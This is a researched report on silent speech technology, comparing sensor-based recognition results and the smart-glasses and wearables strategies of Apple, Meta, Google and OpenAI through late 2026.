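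For commands, researchers more often report accuracy, the share of attempts in which the system picked the right item from a closed list. This is a far easier test than dictation. With 12 commands, random guessing is right 8% of the time. "Pause" and "answer call" also differ in length and rhythm, so a sensor could tell them apart without detecting any consonants. In dictation, every word has thousands of candidates, and the system has to work out where each word ends. An accuracy of 94% on 12 commands therefore doesn't imply a word error rate of 6% in dictation.

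### Short lists of commands

AlterEgo, developed at MIT, is the best-known early system. Like Gaddy and Klein's system, it detects muscle activity with EMG electrodes. According to the MIT Technology Licensing Office's *Wearable Non-Invasive Silent Speech Interface*, the patented version can work without muscle movement that another person could detect. The user still has to articulate the words internally. Muscle signals probably can't reveal ordinary inner speech, according to Benster, Wilson and colleagues' *A Cross-Modal Approach to Silent Speech with LLM-Enhanced Recognition* (2024).

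AlterEgo's published experiments at MIT used small vocabularies. Gowda and Miller (2025) note in *Non-invasive electromyographic speech neuroprosthesis* that in a 2020 study of people with multiple sclerosis, the system only had to choose among 15 sentences. *NasoVoce* (2026) still classes AlterEgo as a command system in its comparison of wearable speech systems. A company of the same name launched in 2025, but its launch does not show that the technology had progressed to free dictation.

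Microsoft's QuietSync adds sensors to devices that people already wear. In *Whispering Wearables*, Srivastava, Winters and colleagues (2024) put a motion sensor on headphones, near the ear, to track the jaw, and electrodes on the headphones and on glasses to detect muscle activity. With nine participants and 12 commands, the system was right 94.2% of the time, which means about three mistakes in every 50 commands.

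A textile choker from the University of Cambridge scored 95.25%. Its fabric carries a layer of graphene, a form of carbon, with tiny cracks that open when the throat moves and stretches it. The university's announcement, *Smart Choker*, says the test used common English words, easily confused pairs such as "book" and "look", and a varied group of speakers. It doesn't give the number of words or speakers, so readers can't tell from it whether the choker did better than QuietSync or had an easier test.

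Sensors around the ear are more relevant to AirPods. EarCommand detects changes in the shape of the ear canal as the jaw moves. In a test with 12 participants, its word error rate was 10.02% on 32 single-word commands and 12.33% on 25 sentences, according to *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025). One drawback, according to the survey, is that systems of this kind have to emit ultrasound continuously.

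The most convincing command test is more recent. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AESSI*, placed electrodes around both ears and asked people to mouth 25 everyday Mandarin sentences. Every sentence had six characters, so length did little to distinguish them. Five participants came back at least 21 days after their last recording, put on fresh electrodes and used the system live without recalibrating it. It recognized 245 of 250 sentences, or 98%. But these were returning users who had each already completed at least three sessions of about 40 minutes, with 250 sentences in each.

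### Free dictation

Much of the research on dictation relies on Gaddy and Klein's recordings of one speaker. The signal processing in Q.ai's patent appears to come from the same work. When they turned the muscle signals into synthetic speech, Gaddy and Klein had a word error rate of 68% in 2020 and 42% in 2021. Gaddy reached 28.8% in 2022 by producing text directly.

Benster and colleagues then cut the word error rate to 12.2% by also training their system on ordinary voice recordings, running ten versions of it and having a large language model choose the final sentence. Running ten versions takes ten times as much computing, which would be a problem for earbuds or a phone. In the same paper, Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, had a word error rate of 2.3% on the data set's recordings of audible speech, so silent speech was still about five times as error-prone.

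*PhonoBridge* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of 24.77% on the same data, which is worse than the 12.2% reported in 2024. The paper gives the previous best as 28.27%, omitting the 2024 result. Its system is simpler, however, because it uses one recognizer and no sound recordings.

Gowda and Miller also trained their system without sound, because people who have lost their voices can't provide recordings of their speech. In a test with 31 electrodes, one healthy participant and a vocabulary of about 6,500 words, the word error rate was 73.5%. Q.ai's plan to calibrate its sensor while the wearer talks aloud would avoid the disadvantage of training without sound, but only for people who can talk.

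The result closest to a consumer product comes from a pair of glasses that sends out inaudible sound and records the echoes from the moving face. In *Synthesizing Ultrasonic Echo Profiles from Text for Open-Vocabulary Silent Speech Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with only 10.6 hours of recorded silent speech from one speaker. To get more data, they had a clone of the speaker's voice read film dialogue and subtitles, then generated the echoes the speaker's face would have produced. With this artificial data and several other improvements, the word error rate on 1,000 test sentences fell from 26.3% to 14.9%.

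| System | Sensor | People | Vocabulary | Result | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuietSync | Motion sensor and electrodes on headphones and glasses | 9 | 12 commands | 94.2% accuracy | User study with off-the-shelf devices |
| Cambridge choker | Strain sensor on the throat | Not given | Common and easily confused words | 95.25% accuracy | Varied accents and speaking speeds |
| AESSI | Electrodes around the ears | 5 | 25 sentences | 98% accuracy | Live, at least 21 days after the last recording |
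| Benster and colleagues | Electrodes on the face and neck | 1 | Open | 12.2% WER | Recorded sentences, ten models combined |
| Liu and colleagues | Ultrasound on glasses | 1 | Open | 14.9% WER | Recorded sentences, five models combined |
| Gowda and Miller | 31 electrodes on the face and neck | 1 | About 6,500 words | 73.5% WER | Seated, no sound recordings for training |

Benster and Liu treat a 15% word error rate as the threshold for a usable system. The figure comes from a 2021 study by Pandey, Hasan and Arif, which looked at how willing people were to use silent speech. According to Liu and colleagues, errors in this range don't reduce that willingness. The standard is generous, because at 14.9% a ten-word message contains one or two mistakes on average. Most people would want to read the message before sending it, which removes some of the advantage over typing.

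### How language models repair and invent words

Benster and colleagues used a language model to correct their recognizer's errors. In one example, the speaker mouthed "after breakfast instead of working I decided to walk down towards the common", and the recognizer produced "after breakfast instead forking at aside to walk down towards the common". That is four errors in 13 words, or 31%. The researchers gave the language model ten attempts at the sentence, each from a different version of the recognizer, and asked for the most coherent one. It chose the only correct attempt.

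Language tools also did much of the work in the ultrasound glasses:

| Stage | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier published system | 26.3% |
| New recognizer | 25.9% |
| Artificial training data added | 23.6% |
| Recordings with a faulty microphone added | 22.2% |
| Dictionary and common word sequences added | 18.8% |
| Large language model added | 17.1% |
| Five versions combined | 14.9% |

The dictionary and the language models removed 5.1 percentage points, more than the 4.1 points from the new recognizer and all the extra data. But the dictionary contains only words from the training sentences, and 242 of the 1,684 different words in the test sentences were missing from the original training set. The finished system couldn't write those words, or a friend's unusual surname, unless the later recordings happened to include them.

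Context can also point to the wrong word. The lips close in the same way for "Pat" and "Matt". Suppose someone mouths "Tell Pat I'm late" and the sensor data favour "Pat" by two to one, but the language model gives "Matt" ten times the probability of "Pat". Multiplying the odds gives five to one for "Matt", so the system would give the wrong name a probability of 83%. The user would find this mistake harder to spot than "forking at aside", because "Tell Matt I'm late" is a plausible sentence. If an assistant sent the message at once, the user would also have no chance to correct it first.

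Qiu and colleagues report that their system wrote "shouting" where the text had "shooting", and that a person who listened to a spoken recording of the sentence made the same mistake.

They also found that a language model has to be trained on the kinds of mistakes a particular sensor makes. When they gave their recognizer's output to a standard model, Qwen3-8B, without any special training, the word error rate was 188% because the model added many words the speaker hadn't said. Training it on error-free phonetic spellings reduced the rate to 66.5%, and adding examples with the sensor's typical errors reduced it to 24.8%. An off-the-shelf chatbot is therefore unlikely to correct the errors of a poor sensor.

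### Outside the laboratory

Laboratory systems often get help that a wearable wouldn't. In the AESSI tests, a screen told people when to start, and the system analysed the next three seconds. Gowda and Miller's participant clicked a mouse before and after each sentence. Earbuds would have to detect when their owner was trying to talk to them.

Electrodes around the ear sit close to the jaw muscles, and Xu, Dong and colleagues note that biting and chewing show up in the signals there. Their system always outputs one of its 25 sentences, so it could mistake chewing for speech. A product would need a reliable way to tell when the wearer hasn't said anything. EarCommand uses a motion sensor for this, and Q.ai's patent describes a low-power mode that monitors for the start of speech.

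Taking a device off and putting it back on can also lower its accuracy. *SilentWear* (2026) describes an electrode neckband that recognized 77.5% of silent commands in ordinary testing but only 59.3% across sessions on different days. The task is easier when the training and test recordings come from the same session, because the electrodes are in the same place and the skin is in the same condition. AESSI shows that good training can overcome this problem for 25 sentences, but none of the systems in the table has a comparable result for dictation. Accuracy across sessions may be the most important test for Apple, because most people put earbuds in several times a day.

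There is little evidence of how well these systems work for new users. A 2026 paper, *Soft Active Electromyography Interface for Machine Learning-Enabled Silent Speech Recognition*, reports 92.1% accuracy on 30 words for three people and describes this as generalization across subjects. But all three had supplied training data, so the test doesn't show how accurate the system would be for someone new. QuietSync's developers say that five samples are enough to adapt it to users with different native languages, which would be a tolerable amount of set-up for a system with 12 commands. The best dictation results each come from one speaker. If Q.ai recorded thousands of hours from a varied group of people, as its patent says, it had a large advantage here.

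Walking is another weak point. Luigi Occhipinti, who led the choker research, says in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Graphene-based wearable strain sensor can detect and broadcast silently mouthed words* that the system can cope with noise from the wearer's own movements. But the department gives no separate accuracy figure for people on the move. Walking could be a bigger problem for Q.ai's sensor, which responds to very small tilts.

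A beard can keep an electrode off the skin, and it would scatter laser light before it reached the cheek. AESSI's designers chose the skin around the ears partly because it has less hair. It is unknown how much accuracy Q.ai's sensor would lose with a bearded user.

Gowda and Miller's system for continuous speech must receive a whole sentence before it can write any of it. That delay is acceptable in a text message but awkward in a phone call.

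### Sensors on, off and inside the body

A 2026 Cambridge review, *Sensing technologies for silent speech interfaces*, compares sensors by where they are placed. It concludes that sensors on the body currently offer the best balance between accuracy and practicality. Sensors inside the body give the best access to neural signals, which makes them most useful to people who can no longer articulate at all.

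*Silent Speech Interfaces in the Era of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-offs between sensors. Electrodes on the surface of the brain give a clear and stable signal but require surgery. Electrodes on the skin respond before the face visibly moves, but they drift and pick up other movements. A camera needs no contact, but it depends on the lighting and may record more than the user wants. Radar can work through a mask, but it also responds to movements unrelated to speech.

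Q.ai's design falls between two of these groups, because the user wears the sensor but it doesn't touch the cheek. That avoids poor electrode contact, but the sensor can still shift between wearings.

The closest published test of this kind of optics involved inner speech. In *Remote optical decoding of inner speech in Broca's area*, Segal, Bar and colleagues (2026) shone a laser at the scalp above a brain region involved in planning speech and filmed the speckle while ten volunteers silently thought "yes" or "no". After a minute of calibration for each word, the system was right 95.7% of the time. When the researchers retested one volunteer a month later, accuracy on one-second samples had dropped from 98.5% to 87.1%.

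The system may not have been detecting words. As a check, the researchers recorded the forehead, where they expected no language signal, and they report that the system did worse than chance there. On their score, 0.5 means guessing, 1 means perfect separation of the two words, and 0 means perfect separation with the labels swapped. For seven of the ten volunteers, the forehead score was either 1 or no higher than 0.1, so the forehead recordings of "yes" and "no" also differed consistently. Each 20-second clip contained only one of the words, so the system may have learned differences between the clips rather than between the words. The study is weak evidence for optical mind-reading, and the researchers did not test mouthed words, which move the skin far more.

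### Sonera's magnetic sensors

Apple's other sensing purchase in 2026, Sonera, could offer a way to read muscles without electrodes. The deal was completed in May, according to 凤凰网's *苹果悄悄买下一家初创公司* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites an EU database. It became public only on 8 September, when the European Commission published a notice (MacRumors, *Apple Acquires Startup Working on 'Breakthrough Sensing Technology'*, 2026). Christoffel (2026) explains in *Apple’s latest acquisition is about technology that sounds futuristic* that the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to disclose certain acquisitions.

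Active nerves and muscles carry small electric currents, which produce magnetic fields. Electrodes measure the electrical signal after muscle and skin have weakened it. But tissue hardly affects a magnetic field, Sonera's co-founder explains in Pulse 2.0's *Sonera*, so a sensor can measure the field without touching the body. In a press release on Business Wire, Sonera said its first chip, the S1, would detect muscle activity in consumer wearables.

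Magnetic sensors could avoid some of the problems with using electrodes for silent speech, since they wouldn't need gel or firm contact and a beard wouldn't block them. But the magnetic fields from muscles are millions of times weaker than the Earth's, so a sensor has to pick them out from a background that changes whenever the wearer turns. The University of Glasgow's *UofG engineers aim to get a grip on improved human-machine interfacing* described the method in 2022 as promising but difficult to use.

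Independent researchers have since used magnetomyography to detect hand movements. In *Live magnetomyography and robotic-hand proxy control*, they placed a single magnetic sensor near the forearm and trained a neural network to recognize which finger a person was moving. They used a different type of sensor from Sonera's, and telling five fingers apart is much easier than reading a sentence from the small, overlapping muscles of the face. If Apple uses Sonera's chip for control, it is more likely to start with the wrist than the face, since Meta already uses electrodes to read finger movements at the wrist.

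## Meta's glasses and wristband

Meta sells most of the world's smart glasses and a wristband for controlling a pair without speaking. Few customers have the wristband, because it comes with the $799 Meta Ray-Ban Display but not with the cheaper models most people buy. Owners of the cheaper models still have to talk to the assistant aloud or touch the frame.

### The range at the end of 2026

Meta makes its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the Franco-Italian company that owns both brands. Meta updated much of the range on 23 September 2026 at Connect, its annual conference.

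| Model | Camera or display | US price at launch, from | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Adventurer | Camera | $249 | 23 October 2026 |
| Meta Glasses | Camera | $299 (newer styles $399) | By September 2026 |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Neither | $349 | 13 October 2026 |
| Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 | Camera | $449 | 23 September 2026 |
| Oakley Meta Vanguard | Camera | $499 | 21 October 2025 |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | Both | $799, with wristband | 30 September 2025 |
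| Meta VR Glasses | Virtual reality display | $1,300 | Spring 2027 |

Meta now sells both more expensive and cheaper glasses than before. The Gen 3, the latest version of its best-known model, costs $70 more than the Gen 2 did in September 2025, when Meta priced that model from $379. The Gen 3 has a slimmer frame, up to nine hours of battery life and six microphones, according to Quintet (2026), in *Meta Debuts New Ray-Ban AI Glasses With Canadian Pricing*. Meta has also started selling cheaper glasses under its own name. Yanko Design's *Meta Just Launched $299 AI Glasses Without the Ray-Ban Name* reports that the $299 pair can translate 20 languages and give walking directions. The Vanguard, a sports model, films clips when the wearer reaches a set distance or speed, according to TechCabal's *Every product announced at Meta Connect 2025*.

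The Audio is Meta's first pair of smart glasses without a camera. Some owners of the camera models have filmed strangers without permission, and the resulting reputation made it into an Android Authority headline, *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag* (Gangwar, 2026). Leaving out the camera also cuts the weight to 43 grams, from between 51.5 and 53.8 grams. The Audio is close to a pair of earbuds in the shape of glasses, which makes it the Meta product most like AirPods.

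Meta is also working on audio in difficult surroundings, the problem Apple mentioned when it bought Q.ai. Meta claims the Gen 3's microphones remove more than 90% of background noise from calls and voice commands. A $150 software feature, due in the US by the end of 2026, will turn supported glasses into an over-the-counter hearing aid for mild to moderate hearing loss, according to *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026).

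Better microphones don't prevent other people from overhearing a user. This is a bigger problem now that Meta is bringing Muse, an AI agent that can book a table or order groceries, to its glasses. Such requests take a whole sentence, often with a name, a place and a time, whereas skipping a song takes one word or a tap.

### Sales

Market researchers agree that Meta dominates AI glasses but disagree on how fast the market is growing. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) counted 4.2 million pairs shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 127% on a year earlier. Meta accounted for more than 80% of shipments, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*, or about 3.4 million pairs or more.

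Counterpoint, another research firm, put the growth at 263% in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026). The two firms probably define AI glasses differently, since the gap between their figures is too wide to come from rounding. If both had counted 4.2 million pairs for 2026, Omdia's rate would imply 1.85 million a year earlier and Counterpoint's 1.16 million.

In Counterpoint's data, glasses without a display made up 96% of shipments, and Meta had 94% of those, according to Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026). Meta is much weaker in glasses with a display. It had 37% of that category, behind the Chinese company Rokid with 41%, according to 凤凰网's *AI眼镜上半年出货量暴涨263%，中国厂商拿下AR细分市场45%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data.

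These shares suggest roughly how many people received a wristband. If 4% of Omdia's 4.2 million pairs had a display, that makes 168,000 pairs, and Meta's 37% share of those is about 62,000. This estimate combines figures from two firms that disagree, and it counts shipments to shops rather than sales. Even if it is off by a factor of two, only a tiny fraction of Meta's customers received its silent controls in those six months.

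Growth seems to have slowed since then. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports that wearables revenue, which includes both the AI glasses and the company's Nuance Audio hearing glasses, rose 20% in the third quarter at constant exchange rates. Sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report.

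One quarter's revenue is a poor measure of demand, though. Some customers may have been waiting for the Gen 3, which came out a week before the quarter ended, and cheaper models bring in less money per pair. EssilorLuxottica's shares had already lost nearly half their value since peaking a year earlier, which analysts blamed on investors' worries about governance, privacy and smart glasses sales.

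### How the Neural Band works

The muscles that bend and straighten the fingers are mostly in the forearm and pull on them through tendons. When someone pinches a thumb and finger together, those muscles produce small electrical signals. The Neural Band picks up the signals through electrodes against the skin of the wrist, and software matches their pattern to a movement. AlterEgo used the same method, EMG, on the face, as did Gaddy and Klein.

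The wearer can use these movements to go through messages, take photos, follow walking directions and control music on the Display, as Thurrott's *Meta Announces New Ray-Ban Display AI Glasses With Neural Band* describes. The band runs for up to 18 hours on a charge. It has to fit snugly, so Meta makes it in three sizes, and at launch customers could buy the set only in person after a fitting, according to Road to VR's *Meta Unveils Ray-Ban Smart Glasses with Display, Launching for $800 This Month*.

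The band can also read letters that the wearer writes with a fingertip on a table or a leg, and the glasses turn the movements into text. Meta announced in January 2026 that it was opening this feature to some US owners as an early test.

The best published evidence for the method is *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, which Patrick Kaifosh, Thomas Reardon and their colleagues at Meta published in Nature in July 2025. They used a research wristband with 48 electrode pins in 16 channels and sampled each channel 2,000 times a second. For handwriting, people held their fingers together as if gripping a pen and wrote out text shown on a screen.

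The researchers trained a separate neural network for each of three tasks, then tested it on people who had contributed no training data.

| Task | People in the training data | New people in the live test | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a cursor with the wrist | 162 | 17 | 0.66 targets reached per second |
| Finger gestures, such as pinches and swipes | 4,900 | 24 | 0.88 gestures per second |
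| Handwriting | 6,627 | 20 | 20.9 words per minute |

The handwriting speed is modest, at 20.9 words per minute. Writing "I'm back in town" takes more than 11 seconds. In a 2019 study of 37,000 volunteers, Palin and colleagues found that people typed on their phones at about 36 words per minute. At that speed, the same message takes less than seven seconds.

More impressively, the system worked for people whose data it had not been trained on, which the best silent dictation systems have not yet been shown to do. Meta's test users could put on the band and write without calibrating it first. Adapting the handwriting network to an individual improved its performance by a further 16%.

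The study has limits. Meta's own staff ran it, and the live tests were small. Because the participants were trying to do the task, it doesn't show how often the band would mistake everyday movements, such as chopping onions, for commands. The band on sale is also a different device from the research version, so the figures are a guide to the method but may not match the product's performance.

### Wrist or face

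Meta's wristband and Q.ai's laser sensor are two answers to the same problem, giving a device instructions that nobody else can hear.

| | EMG at the wrist | Sensing at the face |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy in public | Silent; the hand can stay in a lap or by the wearer's side | Silent, but mouthed words may be visible |
| Speed of writing | 20.9 words per minute in Meta's study | Potentially close to speech, but with many errors so far |
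| Free hands | Needs the fingers of one hand | Leaves both hands free |
| Extra hardware | A separate band to wear and charge | None, if the sensor fits into earbuds or glasses |
| Readiness | On sale since September 2025 | Q.ai had no product, and Apple has announced none |

Speed should be the main advantage of reading words from the face, since people can mouth words about as fast as they speak, at roughly 150 words a minute. But today's error rates remove most of that advantage. A ten-word message takes about 29 seconds to handwrite on the band and four seconds to mouth. The ultrasound glasses in the previous section had a word error rate of 14.9%, so if errors fall at random, the chance of getting all ten words right is about 0.851¹⁰, or 20%. A user who repeated the message until it came out right would need five attempts on average, which is 20 seconds of mouthing plus the time to read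 each attempt.

That comparison is crude, because handwriting on the band produces errors too, and a sensible interface would let people fix a single word. But a system that misreads a name once will probably misread it again. Silent speech would have a clear advantage at an error rate of around 2%, roughly what Whisper achieves with audible speech. At that rate, the same message would come out right 82% of the time.

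A pinch and a mouthed "pause" both take about a second, so speed hardly matters for short commands, and the choice depends on what the wearer is doing. Someone carrying shopping in both hands would prefer to mouth the word, while someone in a meeting would prefer to pinch, because colleagues would notice the mouthing. Q.ai's patents propose a sensor that could read movements too small to see, which would let the wearer mouth commands in a meeting without being noticed.

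Another weakness of the Neural Band is that it exists only to control something else, whereas people already wear earbuds and glasses for other reasons. Many would also have to wear it alongside a watch. Meta's VR Glasses, due in 2027, need no wristband because they track the wearer's eyes to work out what to select and respond to finger gestures, Huamani and Ortutay report. Those glasses contain a full display and connect by wire to a separate pack that holds the battery and computer. Eye tracking is harder to fit into everyday glasses that weigh 50 grams, and it can't select a menu item on glasses with no display.

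### Meta's silent speech filing

Meta has also applied to patent glasses that read the wearer's face to work out what they are saying, even when there is little or no sound. US application 20260253591 was published on 27 August 2026, and the patent consultancy GreyB analyses it in *Meta Smart Glasses Patent*.

The broadest of the application's 20 claims covers a wearable device that uses sensors touching the head or face to detect muscle contractions or vibrations from speaking, then determines the words. Narrower claims cover mouthed, whispered and "sub-vocal" speech (slight activity in the speech muscles that makes no audible sound). These are all forms of physical speech, and the application does not claim to read thoughts.

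Its main idea is to combine several ordinary sensors and switch between them:

| How the wearer speaks | Sensors the glasses would mainly use |
|---|---|
| Aloud | Ordinary microphones |
| In a whisper | Ordinary microphones and contact microphones, which pick up vibrations in the face |
| By mouthing words | EMG electrodes and motion sensors |
| Sub-vocally | EMG electrodes |

The sensors would sit where glasses already touch the wearer, at the bridge of the nose, along the arms and behind the ears. Other claims cover an earbud that could supply extra signals from nearer the jaw. To save power, a low-power sensor would detect the start of speech and then wake the others, much as Q.ai's device speeds up its camera.

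The sensors could be used to check whether the wearer is speaking, which would be valuable even if silent speech never worked well. In a crowded room, a microphone may pick up a neighbour saying something that sounds like a command. If the sensors detect no matching muscle activity or vibration from the wearer, the glasses can ignore it. For this, the sensors would only need to detect who is talking, which is far easier than recognizing words. Meta had been moving in this direction for some time. GreyB traces a 2021 filing that combines contact and ordinary microphones, and a 2022 filing that puts a vibration sensor in the nose pad.

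Meta first filed the application on 25 February 2025, 11 months before Apple announced that it had bought Q.ai, so it was not a response to the deal. GreyB notes that nothing in the application confirms that the technology is on Meta's product roadmap. Its claims may also be narrowed before any patent is granted.

The biggest difference from Q.ai's design is that Meta's sensors have to touch the skin. Glasses can lose that contact when they slide down the nose or hair gets under the arms. The application describes ways for electrodes to reach the skin through hair, so Meta's engineers evidently expect hair to be a problem. Q.ai's sensor instead needs a clear view of the cheek, which glasses may not provide.

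Published tests suggest that Meta's approach would suit commands better than dictation. QuietSync and AESSI did well on short lists with sensors in similar places, but Gowda and Miller's system got most words wrong in open sentences, even with electrodes spread over the face and neck. Glasses touch the face in only a few places, none near the lips or chin. For now, Meta's wristband is probably the better choice for longer messages, although it is slow.

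## Google's glasses and OpenAI's planned device

Google's new smart glasses are due to go on sale in the US and South Korea on 10 December 2026, and their owners will control them mainly by talking. OpenAI has no device on sale, and the first one reporters have described is a portable speaker, which isn't a wearable. There is no sign so far that either company has built silent speech into these products.

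### The Android XR glasses

Google developed Android XR, its operating system for headsets and glasses, with Samsung and the chipmaker Qualcomm. Google leaves much of the hardware to partners. Samsung engineered the first glasses, and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed the frames, according to Shahram Izadi, who runs Google's work on headsets and glasses (*See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, 2026).

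Google is planning two types of glasses. In December 2025 it promised a first pair with speakers, microphones and cameras but no screen (Fortune, 2025). Google now calls these audio glasses. Display glasses, which can also show information to the wearer, will follow later, according to *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* (Izadi, 2026). The name "audio glasses" is slightly misleading because they have a 12-megapixel camera, whereas Meta's similarly named Ray-Ban Meta Audio has no camera.

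| Product or feature | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warby Parker audio glasses, from $395 | Open for pre-order, on sale 10 December |
| Gentle Monster audio glasses, from $449 | Open for pre-order, on sale 10 December |
| Gemini placing orders through phone apps | Shown in a live demonstration and promised for the audio glasses |
| Display glasses | Announced in May 2026 without a date |
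| Frames from Kering Eyewear | Planned |

Google promised in May that the audio glasses would arrive in the fall, and 10 December barely meets that deadline. The display models have no such deadline. Schenck (2026) writes in *Samsung Android XR smart glasses pre-orders get started on November 12* that Samsung's will "have to wait".

The headline of Bonggolto (2026), *Google and Samsung's smart glasses are here, and they're cheaper than Meta's*, is true of only some models. The cheapest Warby Parker pair costs $54 less than the Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3. But the Gentle Monster pair starts at the same price as the Gen 3, and Meta sells camera glasses without the Ray-Ban name from $249.

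Weight is a clearer advantage. The new glasses weigh about 41 grams, according to *You can finally pre-order Samsung's smart glasses with Android XR* (Mehta, 2026). That is at least 10 grams less than Meta's Ray-Bans with cameras, and slightly less than the Audio, which has no camera. The claimed battery life is nine hours, the same as the Gen 3's. The case can recharge the glasses seven times, which would give 72 hours of use away from a socket if every charge lasted as long as claimed. Mehta expects shorter battery life for people who use the camera or Gemini heavily.

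At launch the glasses work with Samsung's Galaxy S phones and foldables that run Samsung's latest software, and with Google's Pixel 7 and later. They don't work with phones from any other Android maker, but they do work with the iPhone 13 Pro, which came out in 2021, and later iPhones.

Journalists have tried the glasses only briefly. Rutherford (2026), in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance*, came to think better of glasses without displays. The article appeared at the same minute as Google's announcement, so it describes an early look arranged in advance. After a demonstration in July, Lee (2026), in *I went hands-on with Samsung's new game-changing AI smartglasses*, was excited by the product but wary of the public mood. Meta's trouble with people filming strangers suggests that this concern is justified, and Google's first models all have cameras.

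### What Gemini does in the glasses

The wearer activates Gemini by saying "Hey Google" or tapping the side of the frame. Gemini can use the camera to explain a confusing parking sign or find reviews of a restaurant across the street. It can give directions based on the way the wearer is facing, send texts, summarize missed messages and translate a conversation. It can also take a photo and edit it, for instance by removing a distracting background.

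Audio glasses can only deliver information as sound. That works for "turn left at the bank" but is slow for a list of eight restaurants, which a person could scan on a screen in a few seconds. Checking a dictated message is also awkward because the wearer has to listen to it.

Google's most ambitious feature is having Gemini operate other companies' apps on the phone. Izadi gives the example of ordering coffee on DoorDash, a delivery service. Gemini prepares the order while the phone stays in the wearer's pocket, and the wearer only has to confirm it. UploadVR describes this app control as a highlight of Google's live demonstration. The demonstration shows that the feature can work under conditions Google chose, but not how often Gemini would get an order wrong.

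UploadVR counts Gemini and Android as Google's two main advantages over the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. It also judges that Meta's Muse Spark model has mostly caught up with Gemini in intelligence, so Gemini's advantage is now mainly its links to Google Maps and the apps on the phone. Those links may be weaker for iPhone owners, because Apple decides how much access another company's assistant has to iPhone apps. UploadVR describes app control on a connected Android phone, and Izadi promises that the glasses will pair with iPhones but not that every feature will work there.

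### OpenAI's purchase of io

OpenAI entered the hardware business by buying io, a start-up founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer. Like Q.ai, io had no products on sale when the deal was announced, in May 2025. The price was $6.5 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). That is more than three times the highest common estimate for Q.ai and more than twice what Apple paid for Beats.

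Ive and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced the deal in a video that revealed almost nothing about the product. In *The io device is mysterious and important*, Lovejoy (2025) called it "a strong candidate for most frustrating video of the year".

OpenAI's later statements have added little. In January 2026 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said at Davos that the company was on track to present its first device in the second half of the year. He didn't confirm that it would be on sale by then, according to Sina's *OpenAI计划2026年下半年发布首款硬件产品* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report. In October OpenAI told a court that it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. Neither statement describes the devices.

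### The reported speaker

Reporters have been more specific. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report from the technology publication The Information in February. In July, Bloomberg reported the details given in Constantin's *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026), and it later reported the device's shape and price. Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* repeats Bloomberg's description of the device as puck-sized and portable.

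| Date in 2026 | Origin | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI's policy chief | First device on track for presentation in the second half of 2026 |
| February | The Information | Speaker with a camera in early 2027; a lamp in development; glasses under consideration |
| July | Bloomberg | Speaker with no screen, but with a camera, a battery and parts that move |
| August | Bloomberg | Doughnut-shaped, priced above $300 |
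| October | OpenAI's court filing | "A new family of devices" |

Much of the press coverage is based on Bloomberg's reporting, so the number of articles doesn't show how reliable the story is. Bloomberg and The Information are separate newsrooms and both describe a speaker with a camera, which is better evidence, though they may have spoken to some of the same people.

The reported dates don't show a clear delay. Lehane promised only a presentation in 2026, and The Information already expected sales to begin in 2027. Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* that in July OpenAI still planned to unveil the product in 2026 and release it in 2027. At the end of November, Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* that OpenAI was still preparing its first consumer hardware.

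This makes it odd that the Financial Times counted OpenAI among the companies ahead of Apple in wearable devices for speaking to AI. OpenAI had a lead in the assistant, but it had no hardware on sale when Apple bought Q.ai. Its first product now looks more like a competitor to Apple's HomePod speaker than to AirPods, and the only wearable in these reports is a pair of glasses that OpenAI was considering.

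### Hiring from Apple

OpenAI has recruited heavily from Apple, which it hopes to compete with. *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. That is four times as many people as Apple gained with Q.ai, although they may not all work on hardware.

The head of engineering for Apple's Vision Pro headset joined OpenAI in June 2026. The move suggests that OpenAI wants people who know how to fit cameras, sensors and batteries into a wearable device. The main design decisions for the speaker it plans to release in early 2027 should have been made by then, so the hire may have more to do with later devices.

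The engineer's move to OpenAI doesn't prove that the company has decided to make a headset or glasses. A speaker with a camera, microphones and moving parts needs many of the same skills, and a senior engineer may change jobs for reasons unrelated to any one product. The move also doesn't show that Apple's plans went to OpenAI.

Apple has accused other former employees of stealing trade secrets. On 10 July 2026 it sued OpenAI and two people who used to work for Apple, OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Yew Tan, and an engineer, Chang Liu, according to South China Morning Post's *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing trade secrets* (2026). The two companies had been partners for two years, with ChatGPT available in Apple's software, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026) called the suit "a major rupture".

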